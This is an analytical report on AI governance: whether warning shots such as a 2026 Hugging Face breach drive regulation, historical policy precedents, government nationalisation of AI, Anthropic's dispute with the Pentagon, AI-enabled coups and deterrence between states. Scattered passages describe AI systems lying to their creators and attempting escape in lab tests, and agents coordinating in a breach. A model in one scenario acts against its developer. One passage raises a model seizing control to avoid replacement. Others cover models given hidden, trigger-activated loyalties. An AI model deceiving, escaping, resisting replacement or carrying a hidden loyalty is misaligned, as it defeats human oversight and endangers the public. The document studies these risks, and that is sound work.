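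School shootings in the United States attract attention but seldom lead to new laws. The issue is so divisive that each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. Single events also tend not to create opportunities to change policy, which more often follow experience built up over several events. A new law doesn't prove that a government has learned anything, since many laws passed after such events just give existing programmes more money.

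### Will humanity rally?

The best-known optimistic view comes from Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. In a June 2025 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*), he argued that if the chance of doom is high, all of humanity will at some point be "aligned in making sure that's not the case". He called this effect "self-modulating", because the greater the danger, the harder people will work against it.

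People respond to dangers they recognise, so a forecast that ignores their response will be too gloomy. But Pichai's argument depends on people recognising this danger while they can still reduce it, and agreeing on what to do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares criticise Pichai in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe him as predicting that humanity will "rally" even though he thinks the risk is high. According to the transcript, he said "that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", which seems to mean the opposite. But his next words, "But I have a lot of faith in humanity", make more sense if he had just called the risk high, so the transcript may have missed a pause after "mean".

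The two authors also report that policymakers they met in Washington often thought AI companies had their systems under control, while people in the industry said regulation would fix the problem. If each group expects the other to act, both may fail to act. These impressions come from meetings held before the incidents of 2026, so they may be out of date.

In another supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could miss a warning, misread it or respond in the wrong way. They recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and there was little reaction. If each incident is only slightly worse than the last, none will seem like news. They call this the Lemoine effect, after a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was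 sentient.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think people could draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. But they acknowledge that a minor disaster caused by a weak AI could still lead to a ban on superintelligence. They compare this to the US invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq's government had little to do with the attacks, but some US officials already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Politicians could use an AI disaster in the same way, but only if they had prepared beforehand. This is close to Kingdon's theory, in which solutions have to be ready before a policy window opens.

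Their last argument is that AI developers can't learn enough from their failures. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and change the design. Six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers, by contrast, retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. After the Hugging Face breach, METR did work out how the agents had coordinated and what goals they seemed to be pursuing, but that is easier than finding the fault inside the model.

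### The argument from COVID-19

Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, treats the pandemic as a test of how governments respond to warnings. His argument concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses and sometimes make them more contagious or more deadly. It has four steps:

1. COVID-19 killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so governments had every reason to prevent another pandemic.
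2. Restricting the riskiest virus research should have been easy, because few scientists do it, often with public money, and in Soares's view it has brought little benefit.
3. Governments did not restrict it, despite campaigns for them to do so.
4. AI has far stronger economic interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract, so governments will probably do even worse.

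The US government changed policy more quickly after a few laboratory mistakes that killed nobody than it did after the pandemic. A series of safety scares involving anthrax, avian influenza and smallpox led it to pause funding for some gain-of-function experiments in 2014 (Evans and Muldoon, 2021). It lifted the pause in 2017 and instead required the health department to weigh the risks and benefits of such research (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021).

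One likely reason is that an event is easier to ignore when people can't agree on what caused it. Laboratories had undeniably caused the 2014 incidents, but the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reports that mainstream scientific opinion favours a natural origin, while several US agencies, including the CIA, lean towards a laboratory leak with low or moderate confidence.

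COVID-19 is also a poor fit for the theory of focusing events. DeLeo and colleagues point out that it was neither sudden nor unexpected to experts, and that it affected the whole world. It still dominated Congress's agenda in 2020, but the laws Congress passed dealt mainly with economic relief, testing and care. DeLeo and colleagues, writing during the pandemic, expected broader reforms to follow, but Congress later removed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's main spending plan.

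The third step of Soares's argument has become weaker since 2022. In May 2025 Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until new rules were ready, and an end to that funding in countries such as China. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the US government seemed inclined to stop paying for this work, but they found almost no international coordination. The US therefore did respond, but more than five years late. A delay that long could still be disastrous for a technology that changes every few months.

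Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, raised a different objection on the forum LessWrong, where Soares posted his essay as So8res (2022). He argued that COVID-19 is only one example, and that a government can fail at one task but succeed at a harder one. Another commenter gave the example of nuclear weapons, which have spread very slowly even though states want them far more than they want risky virus research. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and had the power to pressure those countries.

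An invented example shows how much one case should matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that governments generally respond well to clear warnings. This person also thinks the chance of failure in a case like COVID-19 is 40% if governments generally respond well and 80% if they don't. After seeing the failure, this person should lower the 50% to about 33%, which is a substantial change but still makes a good response to AI quite possible.

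A defender of Soares replied that his argument doesn't require governments to fail at everything. In Soares's view, AI is a harder problem than any that governments have solved, so they would have to do better than ever before, and their record on COVID-19 gives no sign that they can. This reply depends on AI being that hard a problem. If ordinary measures such as audits and secure testing would greatly reduce the danger, governments would not need to do better than they have in the past.

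### Six earlier dangers

The cases below are well known and were not a random sample, so the number of successes among them is weak evidence of how often governments respond well. They are more useful for showing which conditions accompanied good and bad responses.

| Case | Trigger | Delay | Measure | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | A drug that caused severe birth defects; its maker withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961 | Under 11 months | US law of October 1962 requiring proof that new drugs work | Strong and lasting, though critics say it slowed access to new drugs |
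| Ozone | Discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, published in May 1985 | 28 months to signing | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Too weak at first, but later amendments phased out the main chemicals and the ozone layer is recovering |
| Three Mile Island | Partial meltdown of a US reactor, March 1979 | About 17 months to new emergency-planning rules | Better training, control rooms and emergency plans | Improved safety, but also hardened opposition to nuclear power |
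| Y2K | A known deadline, 1 January 2000, when many computers might misread the date | Over 20 years from early warnings to a White House council in 1998 | Repairs, and a US law to help companies share information | Few serious failures, though some people think governments overspent |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No disaster; the US gave up its biological weapons in November 1969 | 28 months to signing | International ban, 1972 | Weak, with no inspections; the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme |
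| COVID-19 | Pandemic, early 2020 | Weeks for economic relief; over five years for the US funding halt | Relief and vaccines, then limits on risky research | Fast relief but weak prevention |

The thalidomide disaster is the clearest support for Kingdon's theory. The drug did most of its damage outside the United States, where Frances Kelsey, a government drug reviewer, had refused to approve it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his bill had stalled. In July 1962, press coverage of Kelsey's decision revived the bill, and Congress passed it because it was available. The law happened to be useful, but its main new requirement was proof that a drug works, and thalidomide's problem was that it wasn't safe.

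The ozone treaty depended less on a shock. Chemists had warned in 1974 that chemicals called CFCs could destroy ozone, and the US government banned them in most aerosol sprays in 1978. The discovery of the ozone hole added urgency, but countries signed the treaty before scientists had confirmed what caused the hole. Few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Governments could also strengthen the treaty as the evidence improved, so the first version did not have to be perfect.

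No disaster prompted the Y2K repairs or the Biological Weapons Convention. The Y2K deadline couldn't be postponed, and the owners of faulty computers had good reason to repair them anyway. The US government lost fairly little by giving up biological weapons, because it had nuclear weapons and doubted that biological ones were useful in war. A commenter on Soares's essay recalled a similar finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg, that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them.

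### Does AI have the same advantages?

In these cases, governments responded best when the cause was clear, a remedy was ready, and the people who had to change could afford to. Enforcement was easier when there were few producers. Another commenter on Soares's essay added that officials are more likely to act on a danger that could affect them personally.

AI has some of these advantages. Few companies train frontier models, and they depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips. Congress already has several bills to choose from. A loss of control could affect officials as much as anyone else. But frontier models have no substitute, whereas other chemicals could replace CFCs, and companies, armies and investors all want more capable AI. AI also has no deadline like 1 January 2000, because nobody knows when a model will become uncontrollable.

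Some kinds of AI disaster would be more persuasive than others. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) sets out eight conditions for a successful warning. The event has to be likely, come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. People also have to blame AI for it, turn against further AI development and have a suitable policy ready.

A pandemic created with AI would be shocking, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. The person responsible could spread the work across several accounts and models, or run a model that no company monitors. A pandemic would also create demand for AI that could develop treatments, just as a successful AI weapon makes governments want more AI weapons.

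The public responds more to a cyberattack's visible disruption than to its technical sophistication. Hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but only for a few hours, and the attack made little lasting impression outside the security field. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, stopped pumping fuel after an attack on its billing systems. The attackers had caused no physical damage, but drivers queued at petrol stations and the White House became involved. Congress would probably respond more strongly to an AI attack that emptied petrol stations than to a more sophisticated one on a software company.

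Under the framework, only limits on AI development count as a successful response, because it is based on the view that building superintelligence would kill everyone. People who consider that unlikely could count better cyber defences as a success too.

### The summer of 2026

The Hugging Face breach in July had some features of a focusing event. It was sudden, and it suggested that worse could follow. But it did little damage, and most people saw no effect on their own lives. The strongest reaction in Congress came almost eight weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

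Coxon's announcement drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. A resignation would not meet Birkland's definition because it is not a disaster, but Kingdon's looser one includes a symbol that catches on. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who rarely take a strong part in these debates. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency".

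Most of this attention went to proposals that already existed. Ted Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing his AI Kill Switch Act. Ted Cruz called it "highly concerning" and pointed to the bill he was writing with John Thune. Thune had said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors the day after Coxon resigned, but the legislature must have passed it earlier. Coxon probably helped these measures gain support without prompting anyone to write them.

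The breach may have influenced companies more. In his resignation statement, printed in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon said that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for US developers to agree on how fast to proceed. In a 2022 comment on Soares's essay, Evan Hubinger had written that this was his main hope for warning shots, more than any change in government policy. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes an earlier statement by Dario Amodei that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent danger. By September 2026 he was calling for a slower pace. The incidents may have helped change his mind, but so may the speed of Anthropic's own research.

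Neither the breach nor the resignation produced a binding federal safety rule for US developers. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had become visible and several solutions were ready, but the White House blocked the politics stream. The Democrats' victory in November changed Congress, but the president could still veto bills.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He guesses that changing Trump's mind, or overriding his veto, would take another event at least as shocking. It could be another escape that interrupted services ordinary people use, or an attack that disabled critical infrastructure. The findings on repeated events give this view some support, since the two events of 2026 would add to the effect of a third.

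### What a severe shock might produce

A severe enough shock could produce a harsh law that few experts helped to write. Wiblin expects that the willingness to act could be 10 or 100 times greater afterward than it is now. Supporters of AI rules have so far tried to interfere with companies as little as possible, but an angry public might want to punish the companies. Many legislators who knew little about AI would join the debate and need a simple message for voters, which Wiblin thinks would be "ban superintelligence".

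Governments have responded to past shocks at different speeds. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission investigated for seven months before reporting. Within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks, the Patriot Act gave the US government broad surveillance powers, some of which officials had sought before the attacks. Legislators in a hurry tend to use proposals that already exist, so the quality of an emergency AI law would depend heavily on who had drafted one beforehand.

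A crude law could still be better than none. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a simple ban would be worthwhile even if it also blocked some harmless research. But a ban would do little to stop a terrorist from using a model that anyone could already download. It might also stop useful medical research while developers in other countries carried on.

A shock could even speed up AI development. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the US government greatly increased funding for science and education, and the two countries began a space race. An AI-assisted attack by a rival state could have a similar effect, because many people would conclude that their own country needed stronger AI.

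### Is a shock necessary?

Some people who work on AI risk think governments may act without a disaster because concern is already rising quickly. Wiblin cites a poll in which 67% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast and only 2% said too slowly. Job losses could increase the pressure on governments to act even if no system escaped its developer's control.

Another argument is that most past disasters did not threaten the politicians who failed to prevent them, so those politicians could safely wait. An AI that could kill everyone would threaten politicians too, and if they understood this, they should take it as seriously as a threat of war. Governments recognised how powerful nuclear weapons would be before anyone had exploded one, though their first response was to try to build them.

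Governments sometimes act on a forecast, as they did with Y2K and the early limits on CFCs, and California passed its frontier AI law before the incidents of 2026. But personal danger motivates politicians only if they believe it is real, and Trump does not. The September 2025 Gallup poll found strong public support for safety rules, but Congress had not passed any by December 2026. Concern seems to be enough to make a state with a sympathetic legislature act, but so far it has not been enough for the federal government.

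### When the first clear sign is a catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI would give no warning, because a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any useful warning would have to come from a weaker system, and people might doubt that it revealed anything about stronger ones. In *The Lemoine Effect* they argue that if governments wait for unambiguous evidence and perfect agreement, most of the remaining hope will be gone.

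*Preparing for a warning shot* gives reasons to expect partial failures first. Companies often retrain and replace their models, so a model that expected to be replaced might try to take control before it was ready. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, and one might overestimate its chances. Slow or uneven progress would allow more time for such mistakes. A reader later commented that the Hugging Face breach seemed like the kind of event the essay had described. But one partial failure doesn't guarantee that people will discover every dangerous ability in time.

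A disaster that most people survived could also come too late to help. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments without slowing AI development much, leaving them less able to regulate AI just as the need became obvious.

Two forecasts in the comments on Soares's essay differ widely on the value of a warning. The forecaster Eli Lifland put the chance of at least one warning shot at 75%. He gave a 50% chance that people concerned about AI risk would have a good plan for it, a 35% chance that they could get it carried out, and a 5% chance that it would turn a doomed future into a good one. The product of these is about 0.66%. Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot was less than 10% likely, but gave an 80% chance that society would respond with more safety work and caution, and a 70% chance that this would be enough.

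Lifland's figures imply a 0.9% chance of success if there is a warning shot, and Larsen's imply 56%. Part of the gap comes from how they defined success. Lifland counted only futures that would go well because of the warning, while Larsen's figure could include some that would have gone well anyway. Larsen also expected companies to respond more than governments, and predicted that OpenAI would move most of its resources into alignment research. OpenAI's delays to Astra in 2026 were a much smaller change than the one he predicted.

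## What if a government takes control of the most capable systems?

A government that comes to see AI as dangerous, or as a source of power, may take control of the most capable systems itself. It can fully nationalise a developer by taking ownership of the company or its assets. It can also use soft nationalisation, which means controlling private developers through contracts, security rules, access conditions and pressure, without owning them. By early December 2026 the US government had not nationalised any frontier developer, but it had used several of the softer methods. State control could keep dangerous systems away from criminals and reckless companies, but it could also give a few officials power that nobody else could check.

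### From monitoring to ownership

The table lists the main methods open to the US government, roughly in order of force.

| Method | What the government gains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Informal monitoring | Early knowledge of a developer's progress | The company chooses what to tell officials |
| Access conditions | A chance to test a model and ask for changes before release | Voluntary under the June order |
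| Contracts | Use of a model on agreed terms | The company can refuse the terms |
| Defense Production Act | First claim on chips, computing time or services | May not let officials force a company to alter a model |
| Export law | Power to cut off foreign users | Gives the government no use of the model |
| Ownership | The model, the computers and control of the research | Needs a law and compensation, and staff can resign |

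A government can monitor an AI developer informally, without a legal order. Two officials could visit the company and ask it to keep them informed. The company would have good reason to agree, since refusing might lead to a formal demand. Congress and the public might never learn of the visit.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The Act lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue and direct scarce materials to defence. In 2023, President Biden used its information-gathering powers to require reports on AI safety tests.

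Outright seizure would be harder. President Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress to do so.

These methods also serve different purposes. The export order in June could only take models away from people. A contract can give the army or the police a more capable model, but that does not make the model safer.

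### The nuclear precedent

The United States has put a dangerous technology under state ownership before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of the country's nuclear material and the plants that produced it. Five civilian commissioners took over from the army, and a joint committee of Congress supervised them. Companies could work for the commission but could not own nuclear material, and Congress did not open civilian nuclear power to them until 1954.

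The Act's secrecy rules also cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain then built its own and tested it in 1952. Allies that lose access to American AI could also build their own, if they can afford to.

Seven weeks before Truman signed the Act, his representative Bernard Baruch had proposed international control to the United Nations. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activity and inspected every country. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could have used its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

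*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the Baruch Plan to a modern proposal for an international consortium to lead AI development. According to the paper, policymakers have been less interested in the consortium than in a national project. The Baruch Plan met a roughly similar response in 1946.

Frontier AI differs from the atomic bomb in several ways. The US government owned the bomb project in 1946, whereas private companies own today's frontier models and sell them to millions of customers. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Chips are a closer match, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to track them like enriched uranium.

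AI differs from nuclear weapons most in what it can do domestically. Governments with nuclear weapons still needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, but a government with sufficiently capable AI might need far fewer of them. Citizens could then slowly lose the influence that comes from being needed.

### Why security agencies might want control

Governments usually try to control technologies that could shift the balance of power between countries. The US government greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and somewhat slowed that of missile technology, but it failed to contain strong encryption. Advanced AI could matter more than any of these because it could invent new weapons. Politicians may be slow to see this, but defence and intelligence analysts would probably see it first because they study such threats. They would only need to believe that AI brings power, not that it might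 kill everyone, so a government could take over the systems while ignoring every warning about loss of control.

Such a takeover might lower the risk of an accident by reducing the number of developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by losing control of a system. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 23%. With two projects, one American and one Chinese, it falls to about 10%.

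But two governments that distrust each other might take fewer precautions than companies do. If the race raised each state project's risk above 12%, the two projects together would be more dangerous than the five companies. The companies also use similar methods, so their failures are probably not independent, which reduces the benefit of having fewer of them.

The calculation also leaves out what a government might do with a system that works. With fewer developers, fewer people could misuse the technology, but each would have more power, and a bad leader who controlled such a system might be impossible to remove. More hopefully, the United States and China might cooperate to keep such systems from everyone else but share the resulting wealth with them. That would resemble the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, though other countries would have to trust the two powers to keep their promise.

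Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build human-level AI. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence or protect it from foreign spies. He suggested that developers and cloud companies might join a state-led venture, much as defence contractors work with the Pentagon, and did not expect the government to simply seize them.

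In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the government shares control with the leading AI developer. After a leak reveals that the developer's newest model may be working against the company, officials join company leaders on an oversight committee to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, they keep using the model, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, they slow down, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to move rival companies' computing power to the leading developer. Humanity survives, but the committee holds enormous power.

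The dates Aschenbrenner predicted have not yet passed. So far the Trump administration has left frontier model development to companies, and even its Super Intelligence Force is to defer to industry on managing risk.

### The case against nationalisation

Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, argues that a state takeover would defeat its own purpose. Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and wrote the article after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. He thinks a country wins the AI race by spreading the technology through its economy, and that a Pentagon project would restrict that spread. Such a project might also be unable to employ foreign nationals, who he says make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier developers. He also doubts that taxpayers who already dislike privately funded data centres would pay hundreds of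 billions of dollars for public ones.

The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports his point about staff, since it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. A longer ban could have seriously slowed the company's research. People who want AI to slow down would see that as an advantage.

Ball also opposes a licensing body like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. He thinks AI's risks are too varied for one agency, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. He prefers national transparency rules, government testing for security risks, and private organisations that check developers' safety claims.

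His proposal avoids concentrating power, but it leaves open what happens when a private auditor finds a dangerous model and the developer disagrees. Someone still needs the authority to stop the release. That authority could be much narrower than the power to license every model, so rejecting nationalisation does not settle who should have it.

### The military's use of AI

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that existing programmes and contracts continue under the new name. The office supports the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data to help commanders find targets. It also has the task of creating an "SI-First" military. The new name follows Trump's order on terminology and does not mean the Pentagon has a superhuman system.

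Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, described the office's mission as "decisive military superiority across every domain". This fits the prediction that defence officials would value AI mainly as a source of power.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also brought the head of a frontier AI developer into military planning. On 30 September he set up Project Meridian, a panel that will recommend new military technologies, with xAI's Elon Musk as one of its leaders. Three watchdog groups sued, arguing that the Pentagon had broken rules on openness and balanced membership. On 23 November a federal judge called the panel's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She has not yet decided whether the panel is lawful.

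### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The clearest test of who controls military AI began in July 2025, when Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic then sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

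After the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two laws that let the government exclude suppliers on security grounds. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and Trump banned its products across the government. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

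Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law concerned what the company did, not its reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version after delivery. But the court found it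 enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law meant (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may still use it.

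On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had been reported by early December.

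The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and an army can't easily rely on a supplier that might disable its equipment. But the government could have bought a different model without designating Anthropic a security risk. The disputed limits also covered two uses that could help a government act against its own people, so it matters who was willing to accept the limits.

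Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could also discourage companies from warning the public. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's statements about the threats from frontier AI in support of the Pentagon. If a developer's warnings can count against it in court, its lawyers may advise it to say less about the risks.

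The case is mixed evidence about nationalisation. The Pentagon wanted to decide how it used Claude and punished the company that would not agree. But it then removed Claude from its systems instead of trying to seize it, which suggests officials thought they could manage with other companies' models.

### AI-enabled coups

Even if a government takes control of AI for good reasons, a few of its members could use the systems against everyone else. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation it would otherwise need. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could make coups easier.

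The most direct way for a government to use these systems to hold power is to replace people who might refuse an order. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. Machines built to obey the president might have carried out his orders. A leader could give an ordinary reason for wanting such obedience, such as that the head of state already commands the armed forces.

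Developers could also give an AI system a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve the public but secretly works for one person. Researchers have already trained simple models that behave well until they receive a particular signal. Forethought judged in 2025 that hiding a loyalty in a major model would be very difficult, because many people would have to do the technical work. That protection would weaken if AI did that work instead.

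The remaining danger is that a few executives or officials could have exclusive access to the best AI systems for strategy, hacking and weapons design. They could then outmatch everyone else, even without a robot army. If everyone had similar AI, rival groups could keep each other in check.

All of this depends on AI that surpasses leading human experts in those fields. A perfectly obedient system could help carry out a coup, so the danger does not require AI to disobey.

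### One scenario, step by step

One of Forethought's fictional scenarios starts with the US government nationalising frontier AI development. The government combines the work in a single programme, Project Prometheus, and puts a scientist called Nathan Reeves in charge. The table pairs each step with checks that Forethought recommends.

| Step | Check |
|---|---|
| The government gives one project, and one man, control of frontier AI | Keep several projects, or have Congress, courts and allies oversee the single one |
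| Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him | Keep different human teams in charge of different stages of the work |
| His private AI adviser suggests making future systems secretly loyal to him | Give other people access to the same adviser, and train AI to refuse such plans |
| His AI workforce builds the loyalty into each new generation | Let independent auditors examine the models, the training data and the code |
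| The army adopts weapons and networks that run on these systems | Buy from several independent suppliers |
| Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House | Require several people to approve large operations, so that no one person commands enough force |

A plot would have to get past every check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four checks and each has a 50% chance of stopping the plot. If they work independently, the plot succeeds about 6% of the time. But a single project has no equally skilled rival to audit it, so one check's failure could make the others more likely to fail. If getting past the first check lowered each remaining check's chance of stopping the plot to 20%, the plot would succeed about 26% of the time.

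Keeping several developers therefore protects against coups, whereas the argument about accidents favoured only a few. Forethought acknowledges that a single project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and guard better against theft. It recommends avoiding such a project unless one is needed to reduce other risks. If one is created, it recommends letting several organisations sell access to what the project builds.

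Forethought also hopes that contracts will restrain governments, because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. The Anthropic dispute makes this check look weaker than it did in 2025, because the Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms but could punish the company and buy elsewhere. Contracts would restrain governments better if all the leading developers insisted on the same terms.

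### Could people still stop a coup?

The simplest objection is that people still control physical force. Soldiers drive the tanks, and the few robots that exist need people to repair, charge and supply them, so Reeves's plan could not work in 2026. Forethought agrees that AI would have to advance a long way first, but points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Part of the army could be enough if the rest hesitated. A president could also use AI surveillance and propaganda to weaken elections and courts gradually, which would not require armed robots.

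Rival agencies are another obstacle to a coup. The army, the intelligence services and the police have different leaders, who would lose power in a coup. They can resist only if they find out in time and don't all rely on the same AI. In another of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack a system that advises the whole army and use it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad support.

Courts can act earlier, while a leader is still collecting powers. They did so against Truman, and Judge Lin blocked much of the action against Anthropic. But she ruled five months after the designations, and judges rely on officials to carry out their orders. Courts therefore defend well against slow abuses but poorly against a seizure of power that takes a day.

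The plotters also have to trust their AI. A leader who hands the army to machines and removes the people who could control them would be helpless if the machines had goals of their own. Forethought warns that such a coup might succeed at first, until the AI took power for itself. This risk ought to deter careful plotters, but it makes any careless attempt even more dangerous.

No mature democracy has had a coup of this kind, so any estimate of its probability is largely guesswork. Several of the checks, such as independent audits and multiple suppliers, are worth having for other reasons, even if the probability is low.

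### How rival states might respond

Other countries would have reason to fear a state AI project, because the government running it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and might be able to dominate them. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that rivals would sabotage such a project before it finished, and that the threat of sabotage could deter governments from starting one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

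Their ladder of escalation starts with spying, followed by secret sabotage of training, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. They think a state could not protect itself by building data centres underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. A national project in the style of the Manhattan Project would be easy to see by satellite, and they expect that China would not wait for it to succeed.

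Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this standoff already exists by default but has to be maintained. They want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They think the standoff should delay superintelligence while states work out how to verify each other's promises.

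Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is a weaker deterrent than threatening nuclear retaliation, because sabotage is a much milder punishment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 10 to a state, having its project sabotaged is worth −5, and staying out is worth 0. Racing is then the better choice unless the chance of successful sabotage is above two thirds. If rivals had an 80% chance of noticing the project and a 70% chance of then stopping it, the chance of successful sabotage would be 56%, too low to deter the state. If the punishment were nuclear destruction, worth −1,000, a chance of about 1% would be enough. Rivals could threaten other targets to make the punishment more severe, but that would also make war more likely.

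Critics such as the forecaster Peter Wildeford doubt that governments would know when to attack. Progress in AI is gradual and much of it happens inside existing data centres, so it is harder to recognise than a missile launch. Even METR, which had seen Anthropic's private figures, could not determine whether the company had crossed its threshold for automated research, and a foreign spy agency would usually know less. A government might therefore attack a harmless project, or wait until a dangerous one had finished.

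Defenders can reply that spying on AI companies is easy and that inspections would reduce mistakes. But inspections require some trust, and the threats are necessary because that trust is missing. An accident at a data centre could also look like sabotage, which is another reason for Washington and Beijing to set up the direct line they have discussed.

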